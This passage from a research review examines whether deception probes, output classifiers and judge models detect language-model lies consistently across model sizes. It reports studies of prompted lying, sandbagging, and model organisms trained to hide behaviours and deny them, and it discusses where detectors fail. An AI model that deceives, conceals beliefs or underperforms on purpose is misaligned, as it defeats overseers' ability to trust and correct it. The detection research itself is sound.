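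Researchers could instead add a latent variable for the shared method, but Kenny reports serious difficulties estimating models in which every indicator depends on both a trait and a method. It is safer to choose detectors that work differently.

Probes at several layers probably add the least. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the pair of instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 71.0%, 5.8% and 4.5%. This is only indirect evidence that probes from different layers are nearly identical, because two probes with equal AUROCs can still make different mistakes.

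Changing the instructions has a larger effect, though not always a large enough one. Scores from probes trained with instructions about evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds of deception correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. A probe for counterfeiting differed from all the others. Probes for harmless behaviour, such as joking and role-play, formed a separate cluster and could help measure the irrelevant properties.

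The four detectors in *Did you lie?* make a better set:

- The instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reads activations during the response.
- A follow-up probe reads activations when the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?". Its training data are questions about which country a city is in.
- A classifier on output probabilities asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the response and uses how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" on each. Its training data are science questions.
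- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation without the instruction to lie and grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10.

SAE features are harder to use. Most of their values are zero, which suits a linear factor model badly, and researchers must first choose a feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how language models score how well a description explains a feature. On three of four such measures, the top ten features from one random draw of example texts overlapped with the top ten from another draw about as much as chance would predict. Choosing the "best deception feature" this way in two models could therefore produce a mismatch that doesn't reflect a difference between the models. The SAE's training data also matter. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe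 a refusal feature from chat data that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

### What labels add

Both layouts have to estimate deceptiveness from the scores they are testing. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* explains that comparing groups would be simple if the latent variable were visible. Probe researchers often have something close to that, because they know, or think they know, which responses are lies. They can then test a single probe with an ordinary regression:

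s = β₀ + β₁y + β₂m + β₃ym + e

Here s is the probe's score, y is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest response, and m is 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one. Suppose honest responses average 0.2 and lies 1.4 in the small model, and 0.5 and 2.9 in the large one. The model term β₂ is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the difference in intercepts. The product term β₃ is (2.9 − 0.5) − (1.4 − 0.2) = 1.2, the difference in loadings. *The Effect of Small Sample Size on Measurement Equivalence of Psychometric Questionnaires* describes how psychometricians test for DIF with the same two terms when the construct is latent.

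The regression doesn't need much data. With 200 honest and 200 lying responses from each model, and a standard deviation of 1 in the scores within each set of responses, the standard errors are 0.10 for β₂ and 0.14 for β₃.

However, the regression relies entirely on the labels to measure deception. In the first section's example, the small model lies 60% of the time when told to lie and 10% of the time when told to be honest, while the large one lies 98% and 2% of the time. If lies score 2 points higher than honest responses in both models, but the labels record only the instruction, the average score gap between the two labels is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0 in the small model and 2 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 1.92 in the large one. The regression's product term is then 0.92, even though the probe works identically in both models. Labels that correctly identify every lie still don't record how deceptive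 each one is, so the product term could also be nonzero if the large model tells more elaborate lies. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) similarly warns that when test scores are used to predict a criterion, the intercepts can differ between groups even if factorial invariance holds.

### Design choices that can produce a false result

Matching layers by relative depth may not suit both models, as with Manek's Qwen models. The deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 22 of 80, 28% of the way through, while *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* searched for the best layer in Qwen3-32B and chose layer 47 of 64, or 73%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses only layers at least 40% of the way through, which would exclude the Llama probe. If the shared depth suits one model less well, that model's probe will be poorer, and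 its lower loading would look like a failure of metric invariance. It is better to choose each model's layer with the same search procedure, on prompts kept out of the test. The type of classifier should stay fixed, though, because different types produce scores in different units. *Did you lie?* let its search choose between a difference in means, logistic regression and a small neural network for each model, which makes sense for comparing accuracy.

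When each model writes its own responses, the large one may write longer answers or subtler lies. A difference in probe scores may then come from the text rather than from how the model represents it. Giving both models the same text removes this problem but changes the construct, because a model that reads another model's lie is not lying. To separate the effects of model and text, each model can read both its own responses and the other's, which gives four sets of scores. If one model's responses score higher whichever model reads them, the text is the likely cause of the difference.

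A standard χ² test treats responses as independent, so it rejects invariance too often when their errors are positively correlated. The roughly 5,000 responses in *Did you lie?* come from 128 system prompts (the instructions placed before a conversation), or about 39 responses per prompt. The questions also come in pairs, one answered under an honest prompt and one under a lying prompt. If responses to the same system prompt have correlated errors, the effective sample size is 5,000 divided by 1 + (39 − 1)ρ, where ρ is that correlation. This gives about 1,040 for ρ = 0.1 and about 400 for ρ = 0.3. Both models also answer the same prompts, so the two groups are not independent either. Researchers can deal with both problems by resampling whole prompts, keeping every response to a prompt together.

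Standardising each model's scores separately can make a probe seem to measure differently in two models when it doesn't. Suppose honest responses average 0 and lies average 2 in both models, with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind. The models differ only in how often they lie, which is 10% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. If a researcher rescales each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the averages for honest responses and lies become −0.17 and 1.54 in the first model and −0.71 and 0.71 in the second. Both the intercept and the loading now seem to differ. The scale should instead come from a set of responses on which the models are expected to be equal. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, subtract each probe's median score on ordinary chat. This makes ordinary chat the anchor, so researchers who use this method have to defend the assumption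 that both models are equally honest in it.

### A proposed design for a 4B and a 27B model

The test proposed here is for two chat models from the same family, such as Google's Gemma 3 4B and 27B. It uses the response layout and checks the result with labels.

1. Choose 1,000 factual questions that both models answer correctly without special instructions. Write 250 system prompts that encourage honesty and 250 that encourage lying, and use each for two questions. Even with ρ = 0.3, this is worth about 770 independent responses per model.
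2. Use the four detectors from *Did you lie?* and add an instruction-pair probe trained with instructions about concealment and a different set of facts. Allow the errors of the two instruction-pair probes to correlate.
3. Train the probes and the output classifier separately on each model with the same recipe. Choose layers by the same search on other prompts.
4. Have both models read 1,000 ordinary chat responses written by a third model. For every detector except the judge, subtract the average score on these responses and divide by the standard deviation. Do not rescale again.
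5. Label a response as a lie if it gives a wrong answer to a question the model knows, whatever the instruction was.
6. Fit the configural, metric, scalar and strict models in turn, with the judge as the anchor. It is the only detector that is literally the same in both groups.
7. Set the cut-offs by simulation. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets without group differences and flagged only results more extreme than 95% of them. Here, the simulated data should have the same two responses per prompt as the real data.
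8. Train a second set of probes on the 4B model with fresh training samples, and run the whole test between the two sets. If this fails too, retraining noise could explain a failure between the 4B and the 27B model.
9. Repeat the test with each model reading the other's responses.

The numbers in the table illustrate what failure could look like.

| Condition | Result that counts as failure | What the failure rules out |
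| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | CFI below 0.90 in either model, or a detector without a clearly positive loading | Any comparison based on this set of detectors |
| Metric | Equal loadings lower the CFI by more than the simulated cut-off, for example because the follow-up probe has a loading of 0.5 in the 4B model and 0.9 in the 27B model | Comparing how strongly deceptiveness relates to anything else |
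| Scalar | Equal intercepts lower it by more than the cut-off, for example because an instruction-pair probe scores equally deceptive responses 0.4 higher in the 27B model | Comparing average scores |
| Strict | Equal error variances lower it by more than the cut-off, for example because a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in one model and 1.25 in the other | Using one alarm threshold for both models |

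The label check regresses each detector's scores on label, model and their product. A term that is not significantly different from zero is weak evidence of equality, because a small study will miss large differences. Klein set a stricter standard for AUROCs, calling two probes equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within ±0.01. For the rescaled detectors, a reasonable limit for β₂ and β₃ would be ±0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms in one model gives 2.1% in a model whose scores are 0.3 standard deviations higher. With 500 responses of each kind per model, the product term would have about an 80% chance of passing if its true value were zero.

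The two checks can disagree. If the factor analysis passes and the regression fails, the labels may be wrong, or all the detectors may have shifted together. A factor analysis can't distinguish such a shift from a real difference in deceptiveness. If the factor analysis fails and the regression passes for every probe, the judge is the first thing to suspect. The large model may write lies that the judge misses more often. If so, forcing the judge's loading to be equal across the two models would make that difference show up in the probes instead.

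## What do accuracy figures across model sizes show?

Several groups have retrained a detector on many models and reported its accuracy on each, though nobody has published the test proposed above. Accuracy tends to rise with the model's size or capability. The broadest set of figures comes from *Did you lie?*, which Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute published in June 2026.

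### Four detectors on 31 models

The researchers started from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, and removed questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. They asked each model the rest with a neutral prompt, a prompt encouraging honesty and a prompt encouraging lying. The lying prompts encouraged lying in various ways, such as pressure, a role or a plain instruction, and half also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The researchers dropped any question the model got wrong under the neutral prompt, to exclude honest mistakes.

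They retrained the instruction-pair probe, the follow-up probe and the output classifier on every model, and set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would raise a flag. The judge model stayed the same throughout, and it also saw the tested model's written reasoning, if there was any. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

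Balanced accuracy tended to rise with capability for all four detectors. The rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always had the higher accuracy. However, the researchers measured capability by a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and larger models don't always score higher on it. Llama-3.3-70B scores 14, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scores 27. The per-model results allow a more direct comparison between the smallest and largest models tested in each family.

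| Family | Instruction-pair probe | Follow-up probe | Output classifier | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4B to 32B | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.85 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B to 122B | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 0.79 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.98 |
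| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.72 | not trained | 0.94 → 0.97 |

Most of the figures rise with model size, but the two probes give opposite results for Gemma 4. The instruction-pair probe detects lies much more accurately in the 31B model than in the 2B one, while the follow-up probe detects them less accurately. The wording of the follow-up question doesn't explain this fall, because accuracy fell further when the researchers trained probes on two other questions. It went from 0.80 to 0.66 with "Were you being honest with that response?" and from 0.82 to 0.59 with a question about whether the answer was truthful.

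Comparing only the smallest and largest models also misses some uneven changes in accuracy between them. In the Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.64, 0.74, 0.87 and 0.74.

Changing how a probe is trained can affect its accuracy as much as model size does. Asking about honesty instead of lying lowered the follow-up probe's accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.87 to 0.73. With its usual training data, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.95 on Qwen3.5-27B and 0.84 on Qwen3.6-27B. Using the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues changed these scores to 0.82 and 0.92, reversing the order of two models of the same size.

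Part of the judge's trend comes from four models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. The judge's lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, are for these models: Gemma 2, the two Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.3-70B. Without the reasoning, the judge gets only a wrong answer to a trivia question, which could equally be a mistake. The Gemma 3 and Llama models are also near the bottom of the capability index.

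### Three explanations for a rising trend

Researchers usually take higher accuracy in larger models to mean that these models represent lying more clearly, with activations for lies and honest responses further apart relative to the noise. If so, accuracy should still rise with model size when every model reads the same texts with the same labels, and this should hold for most reasonable probes.

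Another possibility is that the labels are truer for larger models. Suppose a share *a* of the responses labelled as lies are really honest, and a share *b* of those labelled honest are really lies. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, then

measured accuracy = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true accuracy − 0.5)

where both accuracies are balanced. Take a detector with a true accuracy of 0.95 in both models. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 5% in the small model, it will measure 0.84. If they are 2% and 1% in the large model, it will measure 0.94. This explanation predicts that the trend will disappear when the labels are equally good for every model. It also predicts that better labels will raise all the detectors together, since the factor (1 − a − b) is the same for each of them.

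The judge reached 0.94 on the 2B Gemma 4 model. Since no detector's true accuracy can exceed 1, the factor for that model must be at least 0.44/0.5 = 0.88. Perfect labels could therefore have raised the instruction-pair probe from 0.79 to at most 0.5 + 0.29/0.88 = 0.83, but it reached 0.95 on the 31B model. Label quality can't explain most of that rise unless the judge and the labels tend to make the same mistakes.

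The probe may also respond to a cue that is stronger in larger models. Larger models follow instructions more fully, so one told to play a dishonest salesman may give a more theatrical performance, and the probe could respond to the theatricality. In that case, accuracy should fall on lies without the cue, and honest responses with the cue should cause false alarms. Detectors may respond to different cues, so their trends could also differ, as they do in Gemma 4.

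In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Every model read the same texts, all labelled by GPT-4o, so differences in labels can't explain differences in accuracy between models. The researchers fitted a new probe to each model and chose its layer by cross-validation, testing candidate layers on held-back portions of the training data. The average AUROC over six datasets was 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B.

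The labels can't have caused this rise, but it is small, and nearly all of it occurs between an 8B Llama and a 27B Gemma, which differ in more than size. The rise also doesn't rule out that the probes rely on a cue. The probe on the 70B model classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". A classifier based only on word frequencies did much worse than the probe, so the probe uses more than single words. Testing whether a cue's influence grows with model size would require comparing such false alarms across the three models.

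Very small models may also score lower because they don't handle the detector's question well. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on nine models working as agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. All four scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. Before reading the activations, the researchers added a follow-up question about what the agent had done. On Qwen3.5-2B, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models from 9B up. Testing with only one question could therefore greatly exaggerate the gap between the 2B model and the others.

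### A different test for each model

Keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly improves the labels, but each model is then tested on a different set of questions. The small model's set consists mostly of well-known facts, while the large model's also includes obscure ones.

Suppose a detector's accuracy in both models is 0.90 on lies about well-known facts and 0.80 on lies about obscure ones, with 500 questions of each kind.

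| | Well-known facts kept | Obscure facts kept | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 400 | 50 | 0.89 |
| Large model | 490 | 400 | 0.86 |

The detector seems to work slightly worse on the large model, even though it is equally accurate on both models for every kind of question. If lies about obscure facts were easier to detect, it would seem to work better on the large model.

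Multiple-choice questions add a bias from lucky guesses. Suppose a small model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. It gets 55% right, and if only those questions are kept, 27% of them are guesses. For a large model that knows 90% of the answers, the figure is 3%. If a model guesses correctly and later gives a different answer under pressure, the new answer will be labeled a lie even though the model had no belief to contradict. The labels are therefore more accurate for the large model. This bias is smaller for trivia questions without answer options.

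Asking a question repeatedly helps to remove guesses. For one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten neutral attempts. They then gave a misleading hint and looked for responses that switched to the hinted answer. This method also accepts firmly held wrong beliefs, which makes sense because a model can lie about something it is wrong about. But the number of questions left at the end ranged from 197 to 601 per model, so the tests still differed. A fairer comparison would also report accuracy on the questions that all the models passed, though even these may be easy for the large model and borderline for the small one.

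### When is a false statement a lie?

A model that knows the right answer in one conversation isn't necessarily lying when it gives a wrong one in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three alternative explanations for responses labelled as deceptive.

A model's misleading answer may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a response to the name without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can distinguish a reflex from intentional deception by changing what the audience knows. A poker player stops bluffing when the opponent has seen the cards, but a reflex should continue. Few datasets used to test probes include such checks.

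The model may be playing a role. Smith and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, using a scenario that cast the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, much as a novelist would. MASK's procedure would label this response dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader.

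The prompt may also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually held to that identity even when questioned. But after a MASK scenario, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini once told to stop role-playing. The claim to be Qwen might therefore be sincere, in which case a detector that did not flag it would be correct.

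These problems can affect small and large models differently. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet various system prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally judged most MASK scenarios implausible, while Gemma 3 27B accepted them more readily. The question itself may have made the models more likely to doubt the scenarios. But if the difference is real, the same prompt may produce something close to a lie in a small model and fiction in a large one, and a probe trained to detect lies should score them differently.

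The share of doubtful labels can be large. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 responses in 12 settings from eight model families. They first labelled responses by simple signs, such as whether an answer changed under pressure, and then had GPT-5 review each case with full information. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a text differently if told that it wrote the text. They explain that adding a hint sometimes changes an answer at random, and that a simple rule counts every random change towards the hint as a lie. A model that is unsure of its answers will presumably make more of these random changes. The revised labels are also only rough. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases,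 depending on the category, and each category had ten or fewer cases.

Bad answer keys cause similar errors. If a question has two defensible answers, a model that alternates between them appears to be lying. The UK researchers examined an existing dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B answers questions about dangerous subjects correctly in a harmless context and wrongly when the user states a harmful purpose. A second model disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

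Claims that larger models lie less have all these problems too. Hopkins and colleagues found that larger models generally lied less in their settings, but with clear exceptions. Qwen3-235B lied less often than Qwen3-80B (20.1% of cases versus 23.8%), but GPT-OSS-120B lied more often than GPT-OSS-20B (41.7% versus 25.6%). The setting mattered more than size. Every model lied more than 76% of the time when it had a motive to hide its abilities, but less than about 32% of the time in the settings about agreeing with users.

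In one setting, the models saw examples in which a star marked the correct answer, and then a question with a star beside a wrong answer. A model counted as lying if it chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The lying rate rose from 51% in the 4B Gemma model to 78% in the 27B one. The larger model may be more dishonest, or just better at picking up patterns from examples. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. In that case the model would be making up a plausible reason without concealing anything.

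### Models trained to hide something

Another limitation of prompted lies is that the activations also reflect the instruction to lie. Model organisms avoid this because they are trained to show the behaviour and need no instruction during the test. But it is hard to show that they lie, since a model trained to deny a habit may have learned the denial without ever representing the habit. The UK researchers reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and, for most of them, found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

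Many of these organisms were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose self-descriptions are unreliable even without special training. When the researchers asked the ordinary model about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were false confessions. The rate was 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers therefore trained 13 new model organisms from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. They devised seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, answering mathematics questions wrongly in English, or assuming that the user is a woman. For each behaviour, a base model answered about 2,000 questions with a system prompt describing the behaviour, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the answers and their written reasoning. When the model that assumes a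 female user translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female but then denies knowing.

For the tests, the researchers kept only denials whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because the training had taught that reasoning too, they also checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen3.6. The models that underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94% of new problems.

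The researchers retrained the probes and the output classifier on each organism, and accuracy still fell sharply. The table compares balanced accuracy on the two base models' prompted lies with the figures for the organisms.

| Detector | Prompted: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B | Prompted: reported median | Organisms | Reported AUROC, prompted → organisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.95, 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
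| Follow-up probe | 0.93, 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Output classifier | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Judge | 0.97, 0.95 | not given | 0.82 | not given |

*Did you lie?* describes the prompted medians as results for the same models, but they don't match its per-model figures for the two base models. In those figures, the follow-up probe lost more accuracy than the medians show, and the output classifier lost less. The judge's 0.82 is inflated because the researchers had selected denials with revealing reasoning, which the judge reads.

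Part of the fall comes from the threshold. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The follow-up probe came close, at 0.65. The instruction-pair probe had the same AUROC but reached only 0.52, so its scores still separated the classes somewhat, but its threshold was poorly placed.

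To find out whether the training or the behaviour caused the fall, the researchers gave the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt with the gender secret. The instruction-pair probe and the output classifier again scored at chance (0.50 and 0.51), although the prompt told the model to deny what it knew. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, which suggests that its difficulty with the trained models came from the training. The other two detectors evidently respond to something narrower than lying, which would fit with their having learned a cue from prompts that ask for lies. But all the organisms have 27 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether such a cue grows with model size or whether trained lies become easier to detect in larger models.

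Better probes recover much of the lost accuracy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues retested the seven organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B. Their main probe, a small transformer that reads six layers, had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94 on four of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. Simple linear probes, averaged over the six layers, did about as well in most cases, so the larger training set probably helped more than the more complex design. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the main probe caught at most half of each organism's lies.

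Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone merely asks about it, which could explain the AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they had the model answer a mathematics question wrongly before asking, which put an example of the behaviour in the conversation. This fits their suspicion, but the example may also have made the denial easier to detect for some other reason. Without an independent measure of belief, it is hard to tell a missed lie from a sincere denial.

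### Why accuracy can't settle the matter

Even perfect labels and identical questions would leave invariance open. In the factor model, a probe's score is τ + λη + ε. Suppose honest responses have a deceptiveness η of 0, lies have an η of k, and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

AUROC = Φ(λk / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The intercept τ doesn't appear in the formula, and the loading λ appears only in combination with k and σ. The table gives a small model and two possible large ones.

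| | τ | λ | σ | k | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Large model A | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Large model B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 |

The probe has the same AUROC on the small model and large model A, but its intercept, loading and errors all differ. On average, honest responses score 0.7 points higher in model A than in the small model, and lies score 1.7 points higher. Metric, scalar and strict invariance all fail, which cannot be detected by comparing the AUROCs.

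In large model B, equally deceptive responses have the same distribution of probe scores as in the small model, so Meredith's condition holds. The AUROC is higher only because model B's lies are more blatant. Psychologists see the same effect when a questionnaire distinguishes healthy people from severely depressed patients better than from mildly depressed ones, even though it measures depression the same way in all three groups.

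## Do the detectors hang together in the same way in both models?

Configural invariance requires the same detectors to depend on the same latent variable in both models. If deception is one property, a probe trained on role-played lies and one trained on concealed insider trading should mostly agree about which responses are deceptive, whatever the model's size.

Researchers seldom publish correlations between detectors. They usually publish transfer results, in which a probe trained on one kind of deception is tested on another. Fortunately the two are closely related. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ by computing

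r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the activations in the test data. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so r is the correlation between them, which is what a factor analysis starts from. In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between a transferred probe and a probe trained on the test domain explained 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC. The ordinary angle between the two sets of weights explained 56%. A transfer AUROC near 0.5 therefore suggests that two probes' scores are almost unrelated, and one well below 0.5 suggests that they disagree systematically.

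### A similar pattern at 8B and 70B

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five types of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They added sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They also added a set in which the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they counted true statements there as lies.

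In the 70B model, a probe trained on any of the five types worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on the two added sets. The probe trained on the "pretend to be dishonest" set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, a reversal that makes sense because that set swaps the labels for true and false. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern of successes and failures, which is the most direct evidence so far that a set of probes can keep its structure across model sizes.

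Further training changed the pattern more than size did. In the base models, probes trained on the statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies at both 8B and 70B. In the chat models made from them, the AUROC was 0.59 at 8B and 0.62 at 70B. Two Qwen models showed the same effect, but only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. A developer who trains a small and a large chat model differently could therefore cause a configural failure unrelated to size.

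### Four sizes of Gemma 3

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Google's Gemma 3 chat models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The data covered three kinds of deception: following instructions to answer factual questions falsely, lying in role-play, and responding to MASK's pressure scenarios. Kumar left out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) because the models rarely complied.

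Kumar registered four hypotheses in advance:

- Deception lies along a single direction. A probe trained on any one kind should then reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others.
- Deception occupies a subspace, so several directions together should do much better than one.
- Deceptive activations form a cone, meaning that they combine several directions in varying amounts but never subtract any.
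- The probe really measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token.

On the factual questions, the AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 at every model size. Probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception, however, so Kumar checked whether a badly chosen layer was the cause. Retraining a probe on its original data at the best layer for the new kind made transfer slightly worse overall, by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model. The remaining shortfalls were 0.336 and 0.425, respectively. The probes for different kinds of deception therefore seem to use different directions in both models.

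Kumar also limited probes to the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

| Components used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |

The first row shows only that the direction separating the responses isn't the one with the most variance. Kumar takes the row as evidence against a single direction, but an ordinary linear probe also scores responses along one direction, w, and it separated the same data almost perfectly. True and false statements also overlap along the highest-variance directions in Ying and colleagues' data. The failure of transfer is much better evidence against a single direction for all deception. The table also shows no clear trend with size.

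The results gave little support to the entropy hypothesis. Probe scores correlated with entropy at 0.454 at most, and removing the part of the scores that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. Kumar's abstract contains no conclusion about the cone.

The two models differed most in a test of style. Kumar took probes trained on neutral text and applied them to eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm. The 4B probe's average AUROC fell to 0.759 and the 27B probe's to 0.485, although both had been nearly perfect on neutral text. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983.

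So the 27B probe was more fragile because its training data was narrow, as Kumar concludes. But the recovery doesn't show that the new probes detect deception. Their more varied training data still contrasted an instruction to be honest with an instruction to lie, so they could equally be better detectors of the instruction.

The labels suggest that this happened. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. If a probe couldn't tell these answers from honest ones, each would score higher than an honest answer only half the time, and the AUROC could be at most 1 − 0.29/2 = 0.855. The actual AUROC was at least 0.998, so the probe must be detecting the instruction, or perhaps a failed attempt to lie, rather than the falsehood of the answer.

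### A reversal that appears in all five models

In 2026 an independent researcher ran a transfer test on five smaller models: Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. The test used the role-play, insider trading and sandbagging datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released with their deception probe. The researcher trained each probe on one dataset and scored it on the other two, giving six results per model and 30 in all.

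The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, but 0.468 across datasets. The role-play probes ranked sandbagging in reverse in every model, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 cross-dataset results average 0.52.

A probe that scores honest responses above deceptive ones can't be measuring the deception in that dataset, even though the pattern is the same in all five models. A comparison based only on whether the pattern is the same at each size would count this result as a success. The design proposed earlier for the 4B and 27B models would detect the reversal because it requires every detector to have a clearly positive loading, but it would not detect a cue that pushed all the detectors in the same direction.

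In the sandbagging data, the question's topic is an obvious candidate for such a cue. The deceptive responses mostly answer questions about dangerous subjects, and the honest ones mostly answer general knowledge questions. Classifying responses only by which collection the question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946. This may be why probes trained on sandbagging reached 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging examples even in the 1B model, which could presumably represent the topic without representing deception.

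The reversal also depends on which part of the response the probe uses. In a follow-up on the 3B Llama model, the role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.221 on sandbagging when it averaged over the whole response, but 0.577 when it was trained and tested on only the last four tokens. The role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so averaging over the whole response may mix in a lot of formatting. Removing the tags around the answers didn't help much, though, so the exact cause is unknown.

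Llama-3.3-70B generated all the text in this test. The five models only read it, so none of them was lying, and they may show the same pattern because they all read the same text. The role-play set is also small, with 84 honest dialogues.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got much better results on the 70B model, but they trained their best-known probe on pairs of instructions, not on these datasets. Their better results therefore don't show that larger models represent the different kinds of deception more similarly. A fair comparison would need the same six transfers on the 70B model. Kumar's results don't support such a trend either, since the shortfall in transfer was larger at 27B than at 12B.

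### Why a small model can look blind or perfect

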